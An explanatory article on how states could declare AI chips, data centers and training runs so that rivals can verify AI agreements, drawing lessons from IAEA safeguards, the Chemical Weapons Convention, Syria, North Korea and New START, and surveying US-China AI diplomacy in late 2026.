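# Declarations of AI Compute and Activity as a Basis for Verification Between States

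## What a declaration is and why states might rely on one

In arms control, a declaration is a state's report of specified facts about its own holdings or activities, made so that others can check them. A declaration on artificial intelligence might state how many AI chips are in a country, which buildings house them, what they were used for over the past six months, and what AI research the government and the country's companies are doing. A company or data center operator may write parts of it under the state's authority. No AI agreement with verified declarations appears to be in force. The idea exists mostly in proposals for how rival states, especially the United States and China, could limit or oversee AI development and still have grounds to believe each other.

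Diplomats also use the word "declaration" for political statements, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026, which governments issued at AI summits. Another is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which the United States signed with nine partners, including Japan, India and the UK. According to VOA (2026), the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks that AI supply chains rely on. These promises include no quantities for inspectors to check, unlike a state's report that it holds 400,000 AI chips at twelve sites, which inspectors could test by visiting the sites.

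States already watch each other with satellites, intercepted communications and informants, without needing permission. A declaration gives them a fixed claim to compare their observations with. An analyst who spots a large new building with heavy power lines learns little from the picture alone. But if the other state has provided a list of all its AI data centers and the building is not on it, that state can be asked to explain the omission. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right.

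A declaration also only informs other governments, which then decide what to do. Export controls, by contrast, keep chips away from a buyer, and some proposed chip features would block a forbidden computation outright. Some proposals combine declarations with restrictions like these. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, counts governments' ability to withhold chips from rule-breakers as an advantage, but concedes that this ability is also what makes the subject contested. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

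### Chips, clusters and FLOP

Compute, the computing power behind AI, comes mostly from specialised chips that carry out many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Engineers measure hardware speed in FLOP/s (operations per second) and the size of a computation in FLOP (the total number of operations). The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. A cluster is a set of chips under one controller that can work on one task, and a single data center may house several clusters.

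Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At full speed, each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million operations, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real clusters lose much of their time to moving data. If this one reaches 40 percent of its top speed, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 2,000 chips could reach the same total in 500 days, so one can't infer much about what a state can do from its chip count without also knowing how long the chips run.

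Developers use this computing power in two ways. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. The same chips can often do both, so a rival can't tell from a list of chips what they are used for. A useful declaration therefore has to cover both the chips and their uses.

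### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Both terms come from nuclear safeguards, the international inspections of civilian nuclear material. A declaration can have one property without the other. A blank declaration is correct because it contains no false statements, but it omits everything the state should have declared. If a state listed every warehouse it owns as an AI data center, its declaration would probably be complete, but most of the entries would be false.

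Correctness is usually easier to check than completeness, because the verifier (the party that checks) starts with a list and can inspect entries at random. If a tenth of the entries on a long list are false, a random check of 30 will miss every false one with a probability of about 0.9^30, or 4 percent. Sampling the list doesn't test completeness, since the missing items aren't on it. The verifier has to look for other traces that a hidden facility would leave, such as chip sales or electricity use, and even a long search that finds nothing leaves some doubt.

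### Four questions that cover all large-scale use

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of AI rules into four tasks, which correspond to the four questions below. They use "declared" to mean self-reported, and they count use as large-scale when it involves thousands of AI chips working for several months. The examples are invented.

| Question | A violation it would catch | What has gone wrong |
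|---|---|---|
| Did the declared uses happen as stated? | A company reports training a weather model, but the chips trained a language model | The declaration is incorrect |
| Do the declared uses obey the rules? | A state truthfully reports a training run larger than the agreement allows | The declaration is fine, but the conduct breaks the rules |
| Did declared clusters do anything else? | A cluster's operator reports 60 days of work and runs a secret job for another 30 | The list of uses is incomplete |
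| Are there undeclared clusters? | A data center on a military base appears on no list | The list of facilities is incomplete |

A state that gets good answers to all four questions has ruled out every large-scale violation, because the questions together cover every case. The chips used for a forbidden large-scale computation were either in a facility the verifier knows about or in one it doesn't, and the search for undeclared clusters should catch the second case. If the verifier knows about the facility, the operator either declared the use or left it out, and a check on whether declared clusters did anything else covers the omission. If the operator declared the use, the description is either true or false, and anyone can compare a true description with the rules.

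That conclusion has limits. Chips can be spread across many buildings, so Baker and colleagues say a verifier must look for large scattered collections of them too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can also rent capacity abroad to get around controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules in November 2026 to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. To account for this, either every state with a lot of compute has to take part, or each party has to declare what its companies use abroad as well. The scheme deliberately excludes smaller uses. Baker and colleagues also leave open whether a given rule, such as a cap on the size of training runs, would make anyone safer.

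An agreement that sets no limits and only commits states to being open with each other could leave out the question about obeying the rules and keep the other three.

### The case for declarations, in four premises

The main reason to bother with declarations is that a state may not want to hold back alone. A government that slows its own AI development while its rival carries on could end up at a strategic disadvantage. Baker and colleagues argue that states may therefore refuse to limit themselves unless they can trust that others are doing the same. Declarations could supply that trust if four things are true:

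1. Dangerous AI needs a large amount of compute.
2. Verifiers can count and find large amounts of compute.
3. They can check what the compute did without exposing secrets.
4. States will act on what the checks show.

The full case for relying on declarations depends on four conditions. Dangerous AI must require large clusters, because even a perfect declaration of large clusters would miss a system built on a few dozen chips. Large clusters must also be hard to hide, or a cheater could declare only the innocent ones. Inspections must not expose secrets, or governments will keep the inspectors out. Finally, states must respond to violations, since otherwise there is little point in finding them.

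The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that the computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which is about a millionfold increase. This is good evidence of how much compute leading developers use, but weaker evidence of the minimum needed to build a dangerous system, which may fall as methods improve. The premise that AI development needs large amounts of compute therefore seems safer for the most advanced models of any given year than for models at a fixed level of danger.

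The case for counting and finding compute is that large AI clusters take up space and draw a lot of power, whereas anyone can copy data and code. The chips also come from few places. According to the board, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a verifier could learn a lot from that company's records alone. This concentration may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was building up its own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The more chips China makes at home, the more a count of chips depends on Chinese factories sharing their records.

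The greatest technical doubts are about checking how compute is used without exposing secrets. The board notes that even a data center's location or capacity can reveal something of military value. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, is a partial answer. It lets two parties run code that both have reviewed on data that each keeps private, and learn only the result. The board doubts that it would withstand every state-level attacker. It also reports that experts disagree widely about building checks into AI hardware for use between states. The optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

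Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent ways of checking: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that states could evade the methods that rely on chips and devices until much more research is done, and they say it is unclear how effective the methods that rely on people would be.

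One argument for starting with plain declarations is that on-chip checks would take years to develop and install. The board says a step-by-step approach would therefore have to begin with other techniques, including self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to forge, though it doesn't think self-reports can replace outside checks. The brief describes one scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. A false report would then require the cooperation of both companies. The scheme would be less effective for a developer that owns its data centers, because there would be no second company to confirm the notice.

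Whether states will act on what they learn is a political question, and the evidence is mostly analogy. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival governments cooperated deeply and rather quickly. Both cases followed a shock, so they are weak evidence of what governments would do without one. Whether states will act matters less when declarations are used to build confidence, which the board lists as a purpose of verification alongside detecting and deterring violations. A government that wants to calm a rival's fears can benefit from giving an honest, checkable report even if nobody has agreed on a penalty for false ones.

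### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed risks and governance, and China objected to US restrictions on its AI industry (Pakistan Today, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024). In May 2026, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for trade talks that September. China's commerce ministry says they held the first session of the AI dialogue during those talks and agreed to hold another by the end of November (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

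President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. At the end of his visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both steps from the Chinese side.

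Bessent came close to the idea of declarations when he called for "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers", as quoted in The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. But the United States proposed something much smaller, a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. A state sends a notification only when something has happened and it chooses to report it, so the other side can learn almost nothing from its silence. It would send a declaration on a fixed date whether or not anything had happened, and leaving something out would be a breach. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would require notification or what each side would tell the other. VOA reported that in mid-November the mechanism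 was still not working and senior officials were contacting each other directly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in general. Bessent said afterwards the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA found no such pledge in any written statement from the talks. As of 5 December, neither government has announced a commitment to declare chips, data centers or training runs, or to exchange data about them. There has also been no public report of a separate session of the dialogue in November. The leaders may get another chance soon, since Trump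 says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

Neither the United States nor China seems keen on limits. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and China's foreign ministry has dismissed American calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". These positions don't rule out a declaration, which needn't limit anything, but they make it harder to believe that either side would act on a bad finding.

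There has been slightly more progress within the United States. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. The accord binds no other state and is mainly about how models behave. Still, a government whose companies already keep audited records would find it easier to write a declaration.

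The United Nations offers a wider but slower forum. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 with representatives from 170 countries, and a second session will follow in New York in 2027, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that week that agreement among all 193 members is "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, called this one of the summit's most honest admissions. China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but both China and the United States are also gathering partners of their own. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026), a Hong Kong editorial, counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica, the non-binding American supply-chain initiative behind the San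 Francisco Declaration, and 37 members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. A declaration regime could start with far fewer than 193 states, because a small number of companies and countries hold most of the advanced compute, but it is hard to see the point of one without both the United States and China.

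## Correctness and completeness in earlier arms control

States have declared their nuclear material, chemical weapons, biological research and long-range missiles for decades, and some of those declarations turned out to be false. These cases are the best evidence so far of how well inspectors can check a declaration. Inspectors have been fairly good at catching false entries, but missing entries have more often come to light through spies, defeat in war or a change of government.

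### Nuclear material accountancy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest of these systems. Almost every state without nuclear weapons has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, promised never to build them, and agreed to let IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these inspection agreements. It gives their aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, with accountancy as the main method.

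Accountancy works much like stocktaking in a shop. The state divides its nuclear plants into areas, and the operator keeps a ledger for each one. Suppose an operator handles plutonium:

1. At the start of the year, the operator measures everything in the area and finds 500 kg. This is the opening inventory.
2. During the year, 300 kg arrives. These are the receipts.
3. The operator ships out 290 kg, so the ledger now shows 510 kg.
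4. The operator stops work, measures everything again and finds 508 kg. This is the closing inventory.
5. The missing 2 kg is the material unaccounted for.

As a formula:

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Inspectors then compare the ledger with the plant. Their method depends on the kind of theft they have in mind, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains. To catch someone who emptied a few containers, they make quick, rough measurements of many containers. To catch someone who took a little from each, they make precise measurements of a random sample. (Mauricio Baker later became the lead author of RAND's working paper on verifying AI agreements.)

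A gap of 2 kg doesn't prove theft, because no measurement is exact and some material gets stuck in pipes. The template therefore requires the IAEA to report the amount unaccounted for together with its margin of error. If a big plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its records can be off by 80 kg without any wrongdoing. That is enough for about ten bombs, which is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

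The IAEA uses two figures to decide how much material matters and how often to check it. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
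|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive materials, they aim for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion. Baker cites critics who think a bomb could be made with as little as an eighth of the official quantity. Monthly visits also leave a cheater more than enough time to turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts, although assembling the weapon would take longer.

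### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

The nuclear declarations Iraq filed throughout the 1980s were largely correct but badly incomplete. IAEA inspectors found the listed material where Iraq said it was, but they missed a secret weapons programme that the government was running partly in buildings next to the ones they visited. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the US-led coalition won the Gulf War in 1991.

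The IAEA's template applies to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, so leaving material off the list was already a breach. But it also limits the agency to requesting the minimum information it needs, and in practice inspectors kept to the listed sites. Baker collects several explanations for why the negotiators accepted such a large gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, they thought most states couldn't master all the steps on their own, and they doubted that governments would let inspectors go wherever they liked.

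Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under agreements of this kind. But Baker found no state that had tried to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under inspection. Iraq is a partial exception. After invading Kuwait, it started preparing to use its inspected reactor fuel for a bomb, but the war interrupted the work. Careful accounting at declared sites seems to have mostly pushed cheating elsewhere.

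North Korea lied about its past plutonium production, and chemical analysis revealed it. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Inspectors took samples at the plant for laboratory analysis. One form of the metal, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium, with a half-life of 14.35 years according to the IAEA glossary. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. A batch should have lost about 4.7 percent of its plutonium-241 one year after separation and about 13.5 percent after three years. The samples pointed to several operations in different years.

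North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it declared, but the samples couldn't show how much more. Tips from other governments suggested that it was hiding facilities too. The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. Although the inspectors had done their job well, North Korea left the treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006.

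South Africa had to prove that an honest declaration was complete. It had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them by the time it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and other states wanted to know whether it had kept some of the uranium. Inspectors used old operating records from its enrichment plant to compare the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out, and estimated how much bomb material the plant could have made. Their early calculations left a discrepancy. After more work, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. This is a weaker finding than that nothing was missing, and reaching it took the full cooperation of a government that wanted to be believed.

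### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to check the correctness and completeness of declarations. Some of the changes relied on powers the agency already had but hadn't been using, such as taking environmental samples. Others needed new legal consent from each state and became the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted as a model in 1997.

A state that accepts the IAEA's Additional Protocol has to declare its uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuges, and other buildings on nuclear sites, as well as its nuclear material. A secret plant needs equipment and raw material from somewhere, so each extra declaration gives inspectors another chance to find an inconsistency. They can visit the declared places at 24 hours' notice.

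Inspectors can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country, but they have less freedom once they arrive. They have to start by taking samples there, for instance by wiping a surface with a cloth to pick up stray particles of uranium. If the state can't let them in, it has to try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location. Baker argues that the IAEA still depends on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. The intelligence agencies may benefit too, because other governments are more likely to believe international inspectors than a rival's spies.

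The IAEA's conclusions about a country depend partly on whether it has the protocol. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website, the agency concluded for 2021 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries with the protocol. In 60 others with the protocol, it was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared. In 45 countries without the protocol, it vouched only for the declared material. So 24 years after the reform, the IAEA vouched for completeness in about 40 percent of these countries.

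As of 2023, Baker knew of no state that had built or run a secret enrichment or plutonium plant while the protocol applied to it. That is encouraging, but the protocol has had few real tests. The main one was in Iran, where inspectors found particles of man-made uranium at three suspected sites. Iran struggled to explain the particles and didn't cooperate enough for the agency to work out what had happened at the sites.

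### Chemical weapons and the Syrian declaration

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 gives inspectors some of the strongest powers of any arms control treaty. Members declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and destroy both under supervision. They also declare parts of their civilian chemical industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely inspects declared sites.

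The Chemical Weapons Convention provides challenge inspections for sites missing from a declaration. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any place on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, though it may protect unrelated secrets. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

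No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one and finds nothing loses credibility, may expose its intelligence sources, and can expect a challenge in return. The host can also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. The right to request an inspection may deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much. Even so, states bargain hard over inspection rights. American and Soviet negotiators on a nuclear test ban, for example, couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

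Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. An international operation destroyed them, and the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, so this looked like a success by the standard of correctness.

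OPCW inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. They have raised 26 issues since 2014, and only 7 were resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's 152nd monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large amounts of chemical agents and munitions. The OPCW concluded that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

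The inspectors had known for years that something was missing but couldn't find most of it. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened sites and archives, and the OPCW learned of more than 100 locations that may have played a part in the programme, on top of the 26 that Assad's government had declared. It had visited more than 20 of them by May 2026, when a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Even with the new authorities' cooperation, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

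In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and an ingredient of nerve agents to its declaration. The OPCW restored Syria's membership rights in July, five years after suspending them. In August, OPCW inspectors confirmed that the stocks matched the new entries and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

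The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said in October that the most urgent task was to assess the riskiest sites and secure whatever was left there, according to the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Land mines hamper the continuing search, as does the hiding or destruction of records by Assad's officials. In early November a team found what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The latest public count of open issues appears to be the 19 in May.

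### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987, members have been expected to report every year on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are voluntary in practice, many members don't send them, and no international body checks them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme, which it left out of its annual reports. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Member states spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of mandatory declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that visits would put commercial and defence secrets at risk and still fail to detect violations.

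It is hard to say what an inspector should count when checking for biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample, and the same equipment can make vaccines. AI would pose a similar problem if a few dozen chips were ever enough to build something dangerous.

### New START and how it ended

The United States and Russia checked each other without an international agency. Their New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, including the number of warheads on each missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them.

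Each side could carry out ten inspections of this type a year. If a tenth of the other side's missiles had carried more warheads than declared, a year of random inspections would have missed all of them about 35 percent of the time, and three years of inspections about 4 percent of the time.

The inspectors went only to declared bases. To find undeclared missiles, each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence, and the treaty banned interference with these, such as putting nets over mobile missiles. This arrangement seems to have worked reasonably well. Baker looked at the three US-Russian treaties with extensive checks and found one accusation of serious secret cheating, a 2014 US claim that Russia had tested a missile banned by an earlier treaty.

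Verification under New START stopped well before the treaty ended. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then had to estimate Russian forces that it had previously been able to count. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024".

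In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to the Kremlin, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called it a bad deal that was being "grossly violated", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). No talks on a replacement were under way that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). A declaration system between two rivals can evidently work for years and then end as soon as one of them stops reporting.

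### What carries over to AI

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that can be counted one by one. If a data center should hold 10,000 chips and inspectors count 9,990, ten are missing, and the operator can't attribute the difference to measurement error. Chips do break, so operators would have to prove that they had scrapped the ones they wrote off. Operators could also borrow chips from another site on the day of the count, which the IAEA already lists among ways to hide stolen nuclear material. Baker adds that chip production is far more concentrated than uranium mining and processing.

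Detailed declarations can be useful even when they are false. If a state reports only a national total, a rival must find most of its facilities to disprove the number. If it reports a number for each building, a visit to one building may be enough. A state that lies may also contradict itself. Baker recounts how Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. The shipping documents listed the barite as material for filtering acid, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA suspected was a secret reactor.

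Environmental sampling is the most important nuclear inspection method with no equivalent for AI chips. Inspectors could tell from North Korea's plutonium when it had been separated, but they could not swab a chip to find out whether it had trained a forbidden model. To reconstruct past activity, they would need logs, which the operator may have altered, and outside evidence such as electricity records. South Africa is therefore a better model than North Korea for checking past AI work, although South Africa was cooperating with inspectors.

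Operators can also change what chips are used for through software alone. A state needs days or months to turn nuclear material into bomb parts, but an operator can switch a cluster from weather forecasting to a banned training run in minutes, without moving anything. Verifiers would therefore need to check that the declared uses add up to all the computing the cluster could have done. Because a long run takes time, a monthly check could still catch a 100-day run before it finished, if inspectors could tell what the chips were doing.

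Setting a "significant quantity" for AI would also be harder. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, yet experts still argue about the official figure of 8 kg. An AI agreement would have to keep revising its figure as methods improve.

In a 2023 study, Baker considers rules for very large AI training runs, with verification features built into the chips. Baker is optimistic on balance, finding that states often overcame similar objections in the nuclear case. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which makes it hard to argue that no government would ever disclose the location of a data center. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification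 in 2022. Baker's cost estimate predates most of today's large AI data centers, so it could be well off by now.

The optimism depends on two conditions. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the code and data on them, and nuclear inspectors have never had to do anything similar. States would also have to build an incomplete verification system early, with powers they could expand later. Baker bases the second condition on nuclear history, in which the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities in a state, and took on undeclared ones only after Iraq. The two superpowers first relied on satellites alone, then allowed inspections of medium-range missiles, and only later of long-range ones.

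This is good advice, but the history is a bit less reassuring than it sounds. Although every strong system began as a weak one, weak systems may not usually become strong. States began reporting on biological research in 1987, and there are still no inspectors to check the reports. The IAEA's early system gave false assurance about Iraq for years and was fixed only after a near disaster. With AI, states may not have two decades to learn this way.

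How easily members can change the rules seems to matter most. Baker notes that the IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, and these spread quickly. Each state had to ratify wider access individually, which took years longer and left dozens of countries out. A first AI agreement that covered only declared data centers could still be worth having if it let the parties add new inspection methods and sites without negotiating another treaty.

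## What a state would declare, and above what size

A state's AI declaration could cover the chips in the country, the computing done on them, AI research, and the AI applications in use. Most proposals start with the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Seven include a register of chip locations, and five include reports on how much computing power people use.

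*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out reporting duties in treaty language. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban large training runs and some AI research. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans until it can be done safely. They call their numbers guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. But governments that only want to be open with each other could use many of the reporting clauses without the bans.

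### What each form would contain

If a company had 10,000 H100s in one building, the draft by Scher and colleagues would give its government 120 days to register the chips with a central technical body. The entry would include their location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and the network that connects them. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body had certified its destruction.

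A list like this is fairly safe to share because it doesn't reveal how the company builds its models. Intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centers are anyway. The governments could also keep the list between themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified side agreement to the START I treaty of 1991. But Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to "surveil and strike in a crisis". A government that fears such a strike could see this as a good reason to withhold the addresses.

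The computing form would describe what the chips did. An entry might read "training a language model, 1 March to 8 June, 10,000 chips, 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP." This reveals little beyond the scale of the company's next model, but the evidence behind it is far more sensitive. To confirm the entry, a verifier may want to see the training code, the data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Baker and colleagues therefore say that verifiers most need to protect models, data and code from theft.

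Scher and colleagues would ask for a lot of this evidence. Before a medium-sized training run, the state would have to show the technical body all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training. The inspectors could look at the data but not carry any of it out. A leading company seems unlikely to accept this for its best model. Their draft partly avoids the problem by banning new training runs of the size such a model needs, but an agreement without a ban would have to solve it.

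They also describe a milder early stage, in which the two governments would send each other confidential annual reports. The reports would cover the purpose and abilities of the most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the location and capacity of data centers, but not weights or algorithms. Each side would also tell the other in advance about major training runs.

Research has no obvious unit to count, so the draft classifies it by topic. It restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and allow the rest under monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted. Even a short description of a project can be sensitive, because a rival would benefit from learning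 that a company has dropped one method and moved fifty people to another. Checking a research form would depend mostly on interviews and informants.

On an applications form, a state would declare what each AI system is for, who operates it and roughly how much hardware it needs. These details are far more sensitive for an army's secret targeting software than for a widely known public chatbot. The early-stage reports would include advance notice of major deployments above an agreed size, but Scher and colleagues don't suggest a figure.

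### Who files the declaration

Suppose an American company runs a data center in Malaysia with 10,000 chips and rents them to a Japanese developer. Each of the three governments has some basis for declaring the chips. If all of them do, anyone who adds up the declarations will count 30,000 chips, and if each leaves it to the others, the total will be zero. Including serial numbers solves the overcounting, since the same numbers will appear on all three lists, but it doesn't help with chips that nobody lists.

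Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. The researchers use investment as a rough stand-in for computing power and call the result an initial estimate. If states declared only the data centers on their own territory, the American declaration would leave out all of these American-operated ones. They would appear in the host countries' declarations only if those countries had joined the agreement.

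The host state is the natural party to declare chips, because inspectors need its permission to enter. The operator's home state can order its companies to report on their sites abroad, even when the host refuses to join the agreement. The customer usually knows best what the chips are doing. The draft by Scher and colleagues appears to divide the reporting along these lines. Each state registers the clusters within its jurisdiction and reports the training runs of the organisations within its jurisdiction. In the example, Malaysia would register the chips and Japan would presumably report the training run. Both reports would have to identify the same site for anyone to match the run to the chips.

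Even a willing operator may not have the information to declare. In a colocation data center, the owner provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own computers. When the EU began to collect data on data centers' energy use, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked for a delay until 2026 for data that had to come from tenants, and for guidance on how operators should collect and report it. It also doubted that tenants' confidential data would be secure. An AI declaration would have the same problem, since it is the tenant who knows which chips are in the racks.

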